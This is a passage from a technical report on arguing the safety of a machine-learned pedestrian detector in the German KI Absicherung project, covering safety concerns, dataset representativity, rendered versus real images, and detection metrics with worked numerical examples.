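| Network | incomprehensible behaviour | the network recognises pedestrians by the zebra crossing under their feet, and nobody notices | SC-3 |
| Network | implausible outputs | the network reports a person four metres tall | none |
| Metrics | metrics that ignore safety | at 30 km/h, missing someone 500 m away counts as much as missing someone right in front of the car | SC-9 |
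| Other | inefficiency | the box arrives too late for the car to brake | none |

Willers and colleagues see two obstacles to dealing with rare situations by adding more of them to the test set. First, a test result applies to the road only if the test images are a random sample of what the car will meet there. If testers add 500 wheelchair users to a set of 10,000 pedestrians, the overall error rate no longer estimates the error rate in traffic, so they have to report the added cases separately. Second, people judge rarity by content, while the network responds to patterns of pixels. It may detect the pedestrian in the carnival costume but miss an ordinary man in front of an oddly lit wall, and testers cannot list cases like the latter in advance.

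Unreliable confidence has a mathematical side. A network that sorts objects into classes typically produces a raw score zₖ for each class k and converts the scores into numbers that look like probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

These numbers always add up to one over the classes that the developers chose, even for an object that belongs to none of them, such as a kangaroo on a German street. Abrecht and colleagues call this a "closed world" assumption and warn against reading pₖ as the probability that the answer is correct.

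Willers and colleagues also point to a proof that networks with a common building block, the ReLU, can be arbitrarily confident about inputs far from the training data. A ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the network is made of linear pieces. As a factor α multiplying an input x grows, the scores eventually take the form aₖα + bₖ. The score of the class with the largest aₖ then exceeds the others by a growing margin, and its pₖ approaches 1, whatever the input shows. Pixel values have an upper limit, so camera images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the proof does not establish what will happen on a snowy street. It does show that one cannot rely on a network's confidence to fall when the input is unfamiliar.

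Metrics that ignore safety can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Willers and colleagues stress that counting irrelevant misses makes it look worse. Abrecht and colleagues describe the opposite case, where a test set full of large, fully visible pedestrians gives a good average that hides poor results on the difficult ones. The second error is more dangerous because a team is more likely to investigate a bad result than a good one.

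### The Bosch revision of 2023

Abrecht and colleagues revised the nine Bosch concerns after feedback from engineers and arrived at fourteen. Six stayed essentially the same. Three became six, mainly because the old SC-1, on data that do not match the real world, had covered too much. It is now four concerns:

- Nobody can specify the ODD in full detail.
- The data do not cover all of it.
- The data contain biases.
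- The data come from a different source than the images in the car, for instance another camera or a simulator.

The last of these bears directly on KI Absicherung, with its rendered pedestrians.

One new concern is the choices developers make during training, which the earlier paper treated as a black box. A standard loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) penalises mistaking a person for road no more than mistaking a bus for a truck, although the first mistake is far more dangerous. The other new concern is misalignment between what the developers intend, what they specify and what the network does. Two networks can score the same on the same loss function and still have entirely different weaknesses.

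The fourteen concerns fall into four categories: the open world, data preparation, network characteristics, and analysis and evaluation. They were grouped this way partly so that a company could assign each category to the right team. The first and last categories would apply to any perception component in an automated car, whether or not it is machine-learned. The two entries that the project had taken from the *Strategy* paper did not become separate concerns. Computing time is now a property to evaluate, and implausible outputs are no longer listed separately.

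The revision also brought the definition closer to SOTIF by calling a concern "a source of a functional insufficiency" in the network. The new definition is tidier but no longer fits the whole list. Incomprehensibility is still listed on the grounds that it limits the safety argument, which was the second half of the old definition. A misleading metric keeps developers from noticing that a network misses people, but does not cause the misses. The broader 2020 definition fits the revised list better.

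### Completeness, overlap and remaining risk

The list had practical uses for the consortium. Hüger's talk depicts the two professions as "AI Land" and "Safety Land", which needed a common language. The partners were working on about 80 methods for improving or checking networks. At first they held workshops on one method at a time and discussed what it was good for. In 2021, Nagel reports, they switched to evidence workstreams, which examined several methods with a common theme. The theme could be one concern, such as brittleness, and the partners would then ask which methods helped against it.

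Willers and colleagues list five approaches to rare critical situations but only one to incomprehensible behaviour, which is to use methods that make some of the network's reasons visible. They recommend reliable confidence scores against unrepresentative data, change over time, rare situations and brittleness, but unreliable confidence is itself on their list of concerns. If the scores are wrong in snow, engineers lose a remedy for all four of the other concerns.

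No one has shown that the list is complete. It grew from nine entries to twelve in the project and to fourteen at Bosch, each time because experts thought of more concerns. The *Strategy* paper claims comprehensive coverage for its five insufficiencies. This is plausible because every weakness must become apparent somewhere between the input and the output, but such broad categories are of little help in finding a particular weakness. In its analysis of loss scenarios, the project allowed for "performance limiting factors" as causes alongside the safety concerns. Abrecht and colleagues also note that a single type of sensor may never be enough to detect a heavily occluded person, however good the data and the network are.

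The listed concerns overlap. Missing winter scenes make the data unrepresentative and may also cause brittleness in snow or unknown behaviour in a rare blizzard. Abrecht and colleagues see no problem in this, because a remedy for the overlapping part helps with every concern involved. They prefer two similar entries to one vague one, since developers can control a shift caused by a new camera but not one caused by changing fashion. This reasoning is convincing for finding remedies, but less so for adding up evidence, because one test on snowy images can appear under three concerns and look like three independent results. If the artificial snow in those images is unrealistic, none of the three is reliable.

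Even a complete list of concerns would not show that the detector is safe. The chain from concern to hazard implies that a concern may lead to errors, but it does not imply that a network without the listed concerns makes none. Engineers can also only reduce most of the concerns, not remove them. Willers and colleagues call it an open question when a concern is "sufficiently mitigated", because in many cases nobody can calculate the threshold. Working through the list also does not provide the success rate that a probabilistic safety contract requires.

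Reducing one concern can make another worse. Abrecht and colleagues point out that training a network on manipulated images may lower its performance on ordinary ones or its robustness to other disturbances. Nagel records a similar conflict at the end of 2020, when the team working on training data did not know how to balance overall performance against rare cases. Twelve separate improvements may therefore not produce a better detector, so someone has to test the finished network as a whole.

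The concept is still in use. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) builds on it in a methodology for autonomous systems that has also been applied to railways. Its most defensible role is probably the one it had in the project's final argument, where the concerns were possible causes within loss scenarios. The top level of that argument was about avoiding the unsafe control action, so a concern missing from the list did not automatically leave a gap in the argument. If the team found that the car could overlook a pedestrian for a reason that matched no known concern, it could still write a requirement to prevent this, but neither the list nor the requirements would cover a scenario that nobody had thought of.

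## Arguing that the data are sufficient

Six of the twelve safety concerns on the project's list are about data, because the training examples take over much of the role of a specification. Knaak and Kruschel, of the engineering firm IAV, start from the same premise in *Absicherungsprozess und -toolbox für KI-basierte Komponenten*, that a learning system has to meet its safety requirements through data rather than specific rules. A reviewer who wants to know what the developers intended for wheelchair users would look in the dataset, which may contain no wheelchair users or only a few in bright daylight.

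Training data specify a network's behaviour only loosely, though. Nagel reports that in late 2021 Valeo took a network that assigns every pixel to a class and trained it four times on BDD100K, a public collection of American street recordings. The four trained networks scored almost the same, between 56.6 and 57.7 percent mean IoU (the overlap of predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes). Valeo then ran an "oracle test", which merges the predictions of several networks by picking whichever agrees with the correct answer. Two networks together reached 64.2 percent and all four reached 68.1. Merging raised the score because the networks made some different mistakes.

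No car could use the oracle, since it needs the correct answer as an input, and any difference between the networks will raise its score. But the size of the increase shows that four networks trained on the same data, with nearly the same average, can fail in quite different places. An argument that the data are sufficient can therefore support the claim that developers could train a good detector from them, but it cannot show that the detector they did train is good.

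### Describing what can appear in front of the car

Arguing that a dataset covers urban junctions first requires defining what it should cover. The project called this the "input space", meaning everything that could reach the network through the sensors. A work package led by Valeo began to structure it in July 2019. The work built on a six-layer model from PEGASUS, an earlier German project on testing automated driving, and on OpenDRIVE and OpenSCENARIO, two file formats for describing roads and the traffic on them.

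The partners started with "base contexts", which are street layouts that they could fill with people, vehicles and weather. Valeo contributed two junctions from around Kronach, a town in Bavaria. The partners rated these and 17 others against a list of criteria and chose two for the next batch of images. With so few places, most of the variety had to come from what the partners added to them. If the same house fronts appear in training and testing, part of the network's score may come from having learned those house fronts.

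The team next worked out the dimensions along which a scene can vary, such as the height of the sun or the clothes of a pedestrian. It did much of this at a three-day hackathon in March 2020 and recorded the dimensions in a model built with a method called SCODE. So that software could use the model, the team turned it into an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain, the properties each can have and the relations between them. Valeo drafted one ontology from the top down, while Bosch wrote a program that generated one from the SCODE model. By the end of 2020, Bosch's program had produced ten sub-ontologies, and Valeo merged them into a main one.

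An ontology can also describe how dimensions depend on each other. For their worked example of a pedestrian in sunglasses, the partners wrote down the physical consequences and a chain of probabilities. Such a chain is useful because a generator that draws every property independently will put as many people in sunglasses on the street at midnight as at noon.

The project used the ontology to order images and to describe the digital pedestrians. The images arrived in successive batches called tranches. One work package collected all requests for data, ranked them and passed them to the partners who produced the images, and the structured input space helped the team to define and prioritise the operating conditions for the third tranche. To describe the pedestrians, Valeo wrote a tool, Assonto, that reads the ontology and automatically builds a form in which a user enters each figure's properties.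 A script can later look up a figure by its identifier, so a tester can, for example, sort missed pedestrians by clothing without looking at the images. When Valeo first described the existing figures in this way, it also found points where the ontology needed refining. Nagel reports that Herrmann and colleagues summarised the method in *Using ontologies for data set engineering in automotive AI applications*, a paper for the DATE conference of March 2022.

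Even with a good ontology, nobody can collect data for every combination of conditions. For example, a modest ontology with ten dimensions and five values for each has 9,765,625 combinations. Requiring only that every pair of values occur together somewhere in the data leaves 1,125 pairs to cover, which is feasible but can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. The strategy that Valeo developed in 2020 is weaker still because it compared the data with reality separately for each dimension, so a dataset could have the right shares of night scenes and wheelchair users without containing any wheelchair users at night.

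Valeo also looked for gaps in the data without relying on human categories. One idea was to estimate how densely the existing data cover the input space and to order new images where coverage is sparse. Another was to run the network on large amounts of unlabelled data and add the kinds of scene where its uncertainty exceeded a threshold. A third was to find scenes where a camera network and a LiDAR network disagreed, and to record circumstances such as the speed limit, the road type and the light. If the disagreements cluster at certain speeds, motion blur may be the cause, and the recording car should drive at those speeds more often. These methods can find scenes that are unusual for the network but look ordinary to a person. However, the uncertainty method misses errors the network makes with high confidence, and the comparison method misses errors that both networks make.

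### Accurateness, fidelity and representativity

In 2020 the team responsible for the data argument set out to argue that the training data are balanced, complete and correct. Balance and completeness turned out to be inseparable, so the team merged them. The final version consists of four safety case patterns, which are reusable pieces of argument. One covers dataset properties in general, and the other three cover accurateness, fidelity and representativity.

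Nagel explains only the last of these, but the names of the other two and the project's own troubles suggest roughly what they mean. Accurateness seems to be the successor of "correct", meaning that the boxes and other labels match what is in the image. Fidelity, in a project that relied on rendered scenes, is how closely the images resemble what a real sensor would deliver.

Accurateness matters because a network trained on misplaced boxes learns to misplace them, and a test against misplaced boxes penalises the networks that are right. Achieving it took a lot of work, even though the software that draws a pedestrian has the pedestrian's exact position. Two suppliers, BIT Technology Solutions and Mackevision, delivered images, and although a common format for the labels had existed since November 2019, neither the files nor the coordinate systems fully matched it. The partners wrote scripts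 to correct the labels, then more scripts to fix errors in the corrected labels. Some faults in one supplier's second tranche could not be repaired. In the other's fourth tranche, an error in the projection matrix, which converts positions in space into positions in the image, made it impossible to draw the 3D boxes into the pictures.

With LiDAR, someone also has to decide what the correct answer is when the sensor itself is wrong, even in a simulation. Valeo's simulated scanner imitated the flaws of a real one, so some of its points landed on the wrong object. The first version attributed each point to the nearest object. Valeo later added a second, ideal point cloud, without most of these distortions, as the reference.

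Representativity means that the data are suitably distributed along the dimensions of the target domain, for instance the ODD. It has two parts:

- **Coverage:** every condition occurs at least up to a defined threshold.
- **Balance:** common and rare conditions are in an appropriate proportion to each other.

The team first wrote this argument for training data, then generalised it because the reasoning for validation and test data is much the same. A manufacturer can fill in the pattern for each dataset, using that dataset's own domain and thresholds.

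### Coverage against balance

The two parts require different test sets, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 percent of the pedestrians a car meets are out at night, 1 percent use a wheelchair, and the two are independent. A detector misses 1 percent of people on foot by day but 40 percent of wheelchair users at night. The table compares a test set of 10,000 pedestrians that follows the real frequencies with one that gives each group an equal share.

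| Group | Miss rate | Real frequencies: people (missed) | Equal shares: people (missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot, day | 1% | 8,910 (89) | 2,500 (25) |
| On foot, night | 4% | 990 (40) | 2,500 (100) |
| Wheelchair, day | 10% | 90 (9) | 2,500 (250) |
| Wheelchair, night | 40% | 10 (4) | 2,500 (1,000) |
| **All** | | **10,000 (142)** | **10,000 (1,375)** |

If the test set contains each group of pedestrians as often as it appears in traffic, the detector misses 1.4 percent of pedestrians, as it would on the road. But this set contains only ten wheelchair users at night, so halving the miss rate for this group would lower the overall rate from 1.42 to 1.40 percent, too small a change to notice. If every group has an equal share of the set, the detector's weakness with wheelchair users at night is easy to see, but the overall miss rate is almost 14 percent, nearly ten times the rate in traffic.

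For a test set there is a way out. The developers can measure each group's miss rate mᵍ on the equal shares and then weight it by the group's real share wᵍ:

overall miss rate = Σ wᵍ · mᵍ.

This again gives 1.4 percent, and the 40 percent remains visible. The accuracy of the result depends on the weights and on how typical the images in each group are of that group.

This does not work for training data, because the proportions affect what the network learns. Suppose that retraining on equal shares cuts the misses among wheelchair users to 5 percent by day and 10 percent at night, but raises those among people on foot by day from 1 to 1.5 percent. Among 10,000 pedestrians in real traffic, the new detector misses about 5 wheelchair users instead of 13, but 179 people in total instead of 142. Statistics cannot settle which detector is safer, because that depends on how dangerous each kind of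 miss is, what the other sensors catch, and whether it is acceptable for one group to carry a much higher risk than another.

The data team had left this conflict unresolved at the end of 2020. The pattern of late 2021, as Nagel describes it, makes an "appropriate" balance part of the definition of representativity. This gives reviewers a fixed place in the argument to ask for the reasoning behind a balance, but the pattern does not specify which balance is appropriate. A team could, for example, guarantee each of the four groups 500 people and distribute the other 8,000 by frequency, which would give 508 wheelchair users at night, but it would still have to justify the minimum of 500.

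One of Valeo's experiments suggests that the conflict occurs in practice. Its engineers trained two types of network on Synthia, a public set of rendered street scenes, using seven conditions: dawn, fog, night, spring, summer, sunset and winter. They then trained copies further on a single condition each and, for a fair comparison, another copy further on all seven. The specialists generally did better in their own condition than the generalist. For instance, the generalist labelled parts of a snow-covered pavement as road markings, while the winter specialist did not. So a network trained to handle all the conditions seems to perform worse in each one. However, the scores are averages over all classes of object, so they don't show how much of the loss falls on pedestrians. A car with seven specialists would also need a reliable way to tell which one to trust.

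All of this requires knowing the real frequencies, and the argument on representativity includes a step for establishing them. Gimm and Schicktanz describe one example. The project's rendered images contained fewer pedestrians than real datasets such as KITTI, recorded in Karlsruhe, so the German Aerospace Center (DLR) counted the traffic at its research junction in Braunschweig. Of the 200,000 to 330,000 road users per week, 5.2 to 5.8 percent were pedestrians and 6.1 to 6.5 percent were cyclists. For one day, the researchers also counted who passed through each 0.5 m by 0.5 m cell of the junction. The consortium took the results into account when it specified the images it wanted from Mackevision. The figures are solid for this junction, but they do not cover other cities or details such as how many people wear dark clothing.

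### Why the pedestrians were rendered

Cost, privacy law and danger were reasons not to rely on real recordings. Nagel reviews 14 existing public datasets, some with more than 200,000 images, and finds none that met all the project's requirements. Real drives also cannot be repeated exactly. A carmaker that moves the camera or changes the vehicle cannot compare the results on the same real scene, but it can replay a simulated one as often as necessary.

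Critical encounters are rare in the DLR's data. In two weeks of June 2019, the DLR recorded about 700,000 tracks of road users at its junction. Gimm and Schicktanz searched them for drivers who made an illegal U-turn across a pedestrian and cycle crossing, and found 408. They then looked for near misses by measuring the time between one road user leaving a point and the other reaching it. This time was less than two seconds in only seven encounters. In the most critical one, the pedestrian or cyclist passed the point 1.44 seconds before the car did.

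Seven encounters in 336 hours are not much to train or test on, and the tracks contain only positions, without camera images from a car. The DLR and RWTH Aachen University therefore transferred the most critical encounter to a virtual junction in Leonberg and had it rendered in 107 variations. They changed the figures and their positions and poses, the lighting and the height of the sun, the size of the puddles and the density of the fog. One version stayed as close as possible to the real event. This is probably the best use of synthetic data in the project, because it added variety to a real event that nobody would have staged.

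The value of such images as evidence depends on how they are made. The project's software used a formal description of a scene to calculate what each sensor would record. Earlier simulators such as CARLA were based on video game technology, which uses many approximations to make scenes look realistic. A wall, for example, may be a flat surface with a detailed photograph on it. This is good enough for a human player but not for a simulated LiDAR, which measures the shape of the wall, not the photograph. Most camera models also treated the camera as a pinhole and left out lens distortion, blur, darkening towards the corners and noise from the image sensor, although these affect how well a network performs.

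The consortium used an Intel ray tracer, a program that follows individual rays of light through the scene. Valeo wrote a LiDAR module for it with three settings: one that users could configure freely, one that followed the project's specification, and one that copied a real Valeo scanner down to the tilt of its rotating mirror. Valeo also adjusted the shape of the simulated light pulse to make the output more realistic.

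The content of the images fell behind the technology. When Valeo evaluated the data in the second half of 2020, it asked for more variety in where the pedestrians stood. At the end of that year, halfway through the project, the images still had too little variety of weather and light to test a method for recognising unfamiliar conditions, so Valeo used Synthia for this. There were not enough 3D box labels until the fourth tranche, in the first half of 2021. Later batches were richer, and the seventh included fog and puddles. But for a good part of the project, the teams that developed detectors and safety methods worked on public datasets, so some of their evidence is not about the project's own data.

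According to Gimm and Schicktanz, the sister project KI Data Tooling used an image dataset from KI Absicherung until it had its own.

### From rendered streets to real ones

Networks trained only on rendered images usually do noticeably worse on real ones, a problem engineers call the domain gap. Gimm and Schicktanz describe the aim of the project's data work cautiously, as a prototype dataset for assessing whether synthetic data are a suitable substitute for real data.

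Valeo made little progress on its part of that examination. The company planned to measure how a network's performance changes with image quality, then to train the network further on better images in several steps to find out how many it needs, ideally using 500 high-quality images. These would have been photorealistic renderings, not photographs. The experiments that Nagel reports from this work package used public data. Some compared conditions within Synthia, a fully rendered dataset. Others took networks trained on real street images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a set of real images with fog, snow and night scenes. None of the experiments trained a network on rendered images and tested it on real ones.

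A related study shows that even a small change in sensor position can leave a gap in the data. Many public datasets come from cars with a LiDAR on the roof, but manufacturers would rather put it at bumper height, where it needs no extra structure. Valeo compared both positions in a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Laser points from the roof sensor covered a pedestrian's upper body much more densely than the legs, while the lower sensors covered the whole body. Valeo had wanted to use the project's simulated data to find out how much retraining such a move requires, but gave up because the data came late and the simulated sensors had problems with coordinates and timing.

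Tests on rendered images support some claims better than others, and they work well for comparisons. If a detector finds the pedestrian in the Leonberg scene in light fog but misses them in dense fog, with everything else unchanged, then the fog is responsible, at least in the simulated world. Real recordings can't show this as clearly, because the light, the traffic and people's clothes are also different on a foggy day. Rendered scenes are also useful for finding possible weaknesses. A weakness that appears in simulation may be an artefact of the rendering, but engineers can use it to decide which real images to collect next. They can also repeat the identical test after every change to the network.

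Such a test cannot deliver an error rate for the road. For a condition c, such as fog or a person in a wheelchair, the real miss rate is

mᶜ(real) = mᶜ(rendered) + δᶜ,

where δᶜ is the domain gap for that condition. A detector that misses 2 percent of rendered pedestrians in fog misses 2 percent of real ones only if δ happens to be zero. To measure δ, engineers need real, labelled images of the same condition. For ordinary daylight they have plenty. For the near miss with a turning car, or the wheelchair user at night, they have almost none, which is why they rendered these scenes in the first place. They can measure the gap where real images exist and assume that it is no larger elsewhere, but the safety case then has to state this as an assumption, and it is least certain for exactly the cases that matter most. Effects that nobody modelled are a further limit. If the simulation has no spray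 behind lorries, the detector can pass every rendered test and still fail on the first wet motorway slip road.

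## Four types of evidence, and what measured error rates can show

Tests on rendered images cannot show a detector's error rate on the road, so a safety argument needs other evidence too. The project used dependability theory, the study of how faults in computer systems turn into failures, to work out which kinds. In the standard model, which Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues published in 2004, a fault such as a programming mistake puts the system into an erroneous state, which leads to a failure unless something stops it. Engineers can therefore remove the fault or keep the error from spreading.

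Project members applied this model to neural networks in 2022, and Burton worked it out more formally the same year. As in the chain from safety concern to hazard, an underlying cause leads to an insufficiency and then to a wrong output. But the failure is now a violation of the safety contract, and it occurs only if post-processing (software that checks the network's output) does not compensate for the error.

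Suppose nearly every zebra crossing in the training images has someone on it. The network learns to treat the stripes as a sign of a pedestrian and reports a person on an empty crossing. The car brakes unnecessarily, and the car behind runs into it. Engineers can collect evidence at four points in this sequence. They can count how often the detector reports people who are not there, test whether it relies on the stripes, show that the training data now include enough empty crossings, and measure what share of the false detections a comparison with the LiDAR filters out. Burton calls that share the "diagnostic coverage".

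| Type of evidence | Invented example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual failure rates | the detector misses 12 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test | an estimate for situations like those in the test | rare situations and very low rates |
| Evaluation of insufficiencies | sensor noise lowers the detection rate from 98 to 91% | the presence or absence of one weakness | how often this weakness leads to a failure |
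| Effectiveness of design-time controls | the training data cover all light conditions in the ODD | the developers acted against a known cause | whether the finished network is good enough |
| Effectiveness of operation-time controls | a monitor flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs | fewer errors reach the brakes | errors that the monitor misses too |

Burton holds that no single type of evidence will normally be enough. Error counts cover a tiny part of what the car may meet, and because networks can react sharply to small changes, a correct result on one image is weak evidence about a similar one. Tests for particular weaknesses help explain the errors, but someone still has to argue that these weaknesses account for the dangerous failures. Developers often can't measure how much a design-time control improved the detector, so this evidence mainly shows how thorough they were. For some missed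 pedestrians, there may be no effective check while the car is driving. Burton calls the step from all the evidence to the claim of safety a "leap of faith", which a good combination of evidence makes as small as possible.

### Counting detections and misses

Failure rates look like the most direct of the four, but they depend on several choices about what to count. A box that matches a real pedestrian is a true positive. A box that matches nobody is a false positive, or false alarm, and a pedestrian without a matching box is a false negative, or miss. Boxes almost never match to the pixel, so testers use the intersection over union (IoU) of the detected box D and the true box G:

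IoU = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|.

If both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 high, but the detector has placed its box 10 pixels too far to the left, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Pascal VOC benchmark requires an IoU of 0.5 and KITTI uses 0.7. The same box therefore counts as a hit under Pascal VOC, but as both a miss and a false alarm under KITTI.

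This can considerably change the result for a whole test set. In an invented example, a detector outputs 980 boxes for 1,000 pedestrians. Of these boxes, 900 have an IoU above 0.7, 70 between 0.5 and 0.7, and 10 between 0.3 and 0.5.

| IoU threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 980 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 970 | 30 | 10 | 3% |
| 0.7 | 900 | 100 | 80 | 10% |

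The detector is the same in every row. If the car only has to brake, a loose box around someone 15 m ahead may be good enough, but steering past that person requires a more exact position. Project members therefore wanted every test report to justify its threshold, though even a high IoU does not prove that a box is safe.

There is no count of true negatives, the places where the detector correctly reports nobody. An image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels contains about 1.1 trillion possible boxes, and almost none of them fits a pedestrian. If each empty box counted as a correct answer, a detector that never reported anyone would be more than 99.999999 percent accurate. Testers instead use two ratios that leave out the empty boxes:

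precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. False alarms lower the precision, misses lower the recall, and the miss rate is 1 minus the recall.

Both ratios also depend on a second threshold, the confidence score that a box needs to count. Average precision (AP) summarises the trade-off between misses and false alarms as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose an image shows four pedestrians, and the detector's boxes, in order of decreasing confidence, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The detector finds the first two pedestrians at a precision of 1 and the third at ¾, and misses the fourth. The AP is then ¼ · 1 + ¼ · 1 + ¼ · ¾ ≈ 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of the AP over all classes, such as pedestrians, cars and cyclists. mAP is a reasonable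 way to rank detectors, but it doesn't reflect how far away the missed pedestrian is.

### What averages hide

Work that KI Absicherung funded shows how much this matters on real images. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2022) examines the usual test on CityPersons, a public collection of street images. The test leaves out people who are less than 65 percent visible or less than 50 pixels high, and its score is the miss rate averaged over nine levels of false alarms. A published detector called BGCNet scores 8.8 percent on this "reasonable" subset and 43.9 percent on the heavily occluded people it excludes.

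The subset can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car if something hides enough of them. Feifel and colleagues therefore regrouped the pedestrians. They calculated that a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road needs about 22 m to stop, including some margin, and classed every clearly visible pedestrian within that distance as "foreground". There were 348 of these and 1,269 clearly visible pedestrians farther away, so an average over both groups mostly reflects the distant ones.

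They then trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs. One measure covered the foreground and counted only "ghost detections", which are unrelated to any pedestrian, as false alarms. The design that ranked second on the standard score came last on this measure, while the design with the worst standard score came close to the best. A team that picks its detector by the standard score may therefore pick the wrong one for braking.

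An average can also make a detector look worse than it is where it matters. In *From Evaluation to Verification*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues at Bosch tested a network on 1,196 simulated pedestrians up to 120 m away. The IoU fell roughly linearly with distance, so the mean understated the network's performance nearby and overstated it far away. They propose treating each relevant pedestrian as a test that the network must pass. On their test set, they could choose the detection criterion so that the network found everyone within a certain distance, but tuning it on the same images makes the result look better than it would on new ones.

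### Weighting misses by danger

The usual measures rate how well a detector finds all objects, *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) argues, when the car mainly needs those that may interfere with its driving. Safety-aware metrics try to give these more weight. Volk and colleagues, who first presented their metric in 2020, start from ordinary scores for detection and tracking, and demand more accurate boxes for nearby objects. They then predict where everyone will be during the time the car needs to brake, plus 10 percent. If a road user whom the detector missed would come closer than a safe distance, the metric estimates the speed of the impact and multiplies the score by a factor for the likely harm:

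- 0.9 for almost no effect
- 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries
- 0.5 for a risk of serious injuries
- 0 for a probable death

Only the worst miss in each frame counts toward the score. Late detection lowers the score further, and it drops to zero once the delay exceeds the braking time.

In one KITTI scene, where the researchers had raised the speeds to create a collision course, the detector found five of nine road users and raised no false alarms, giving it 100 percent precision and 56 percent recall. Its safety score was 0 because one of the four road users it missed was a cyclist in danger of being killed.

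*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor metric from the same group at Tübingen. It multiplies how critical an object is by how severe a collision would be, and gives the worst miss 16 times the weight of an ordinary one. For pedestrians, severity depends on the car's speed and the person's age, so missing an old person can count for more than missing a young one. In a simulated example, a car approaches a junction without detecting a vehicle coming from the left. Over 28 frames, the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93.

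Researchers disagree about how to measure danger. Distance alone ignores whether the car and the pedestrian are moving towards each other, so several metrics use the time to collision. But *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) objects that these metrics assume everyone keeps a constant speed and direction, which pedestrians often don't. Gamerdinger and colleagues avoid this problem by treating every pedestrian within a certain radius as critical. The radius is about 5 to 6 m at normal walking speed. This method is simple and cautious close to the car, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 6 m in less than half a second.

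The larger difficulty is turning such a score into a target for a safety contract. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good, low probability of minor injuries". In the successor, the same range is "bad, low probability of minor injuries". The scores also vary with the scene. On a simulated country road with only two other road users, one detector scored 0.79, or "very good", with a recall of 14 percent, because the object it mostly missed was too far away to matter. Safety-aware metrics are useful for finding dangerous misses that do not show up in an average, and for comparing detectors on the same scenes. For an acceptance criterion, a plain miss rate among pedestrians within the stopping distance is easier to defend, because its meaning does not depend on a choice of weights.

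### Confident errors and uncertain cases

The metrics so far treat every miss as final, although a later component may still catch it if the network signals that it is unsure. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, therefore sort answers by whether they are correct and by whether the confidence exceeds a threshold. They define two rates:

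- **Remaining accuracy rate:** the share of all cases in which the network is confident and correct.
- **Remaining error rate:** the share of all cases in which it is confident and wrong.

The rest are uncertain cases, in which the car can switch to a fallback such as slowing down. Lowering the rate of confident errors also tends to lower the remaining accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, the researchers could cut confident errors from almost 12 percent to 2 percent, but the remaining accuracy was then only 75 percent. The other 23 percent of answers were uncertain, and a car that slowed down for every one of them would hardly be usable.

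In 2022, project members gave an example of a target for the pedestrian detector: a remaining accuracy rate of 95 percent, with the remaining errors spread equally over all scenarios. For 1,000 pedestrians, this means 950 confident and correct detections. The target does not say what happens to the other 50, as two invented detectors show:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and correct | 950 | 950 |
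| Uncertain | 40 | 10 |
| Confident and wrong | 10 | 40 |
| Remaining accuracy rate | 95% | 95% |
| Remaining error rate | 1% | 4% |
| Left over if a monitor resolves 90% of the uncertain cases | 14 | 41 |

Both detectors meet the target, but detector B leaves almost three times as many pedestrians unprotected. The contract therefore also needs a limit on the remaining error rate. Comparison with radar or LiDAR may catch some of the confident errors, and the project members counted on it. Any claim about how many it catches needs its own evidence.

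The idea is also hard to apply to detection. Henne and colleagues tested it on image classification, where the network gives an answer and a confidence for every picture. A pedestrian whom a detector misses usually has no box and so no confidence score. Unless the detector also passes on its low-confidence detections, testers have to count every such pedestrian as a confident error. Passing them on, however, adds ghost detections. Feifel and colleagues looked for the highest confidence threshold at which each of their detectors missed the fewest foreground pedestrians. At that threshold, even the best detector in this respect produced 0.48 ghost detections per image, which at 25 frames per second would be 12 every second for the later software to reject.

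### How many pedestrians a test needs

Suppose the choice of metric is settled, and a detector finds all n pedestrians in a test. Its true miss rate p may still be above zero. If the n pedestrians are an independent random sample from traffic, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out every value of p that would make such a perfect result less than 5 percent likely. The limit is where

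(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the test's upper bound on p at 95 percent confidence.

| Miss rate to rule out | Pedestrians needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 3,000,000 |

A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the test for 0.1 percent then needs roughly 4,700 pedestrians. If the developers retrain the network to remove the miss, strictly the count starts again, because the network is new. Rejecting a detector is much quicker. If the target is 0.1 percent and the detector misses 10 of the first 1,000 pedestrians, testing can stop.

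Of the 44 detectors that Feifel and colleagues trained, 37 found all 348 foreground pedestrians once the confidence threshold was low enough, and the other seven missed one each. Finding all 348 only rules out miss rates above about 0.9 percent, or one person in 116. Even this bound is optimistic, because the researchers had used the same images to choose the final version of each network and its threshold.

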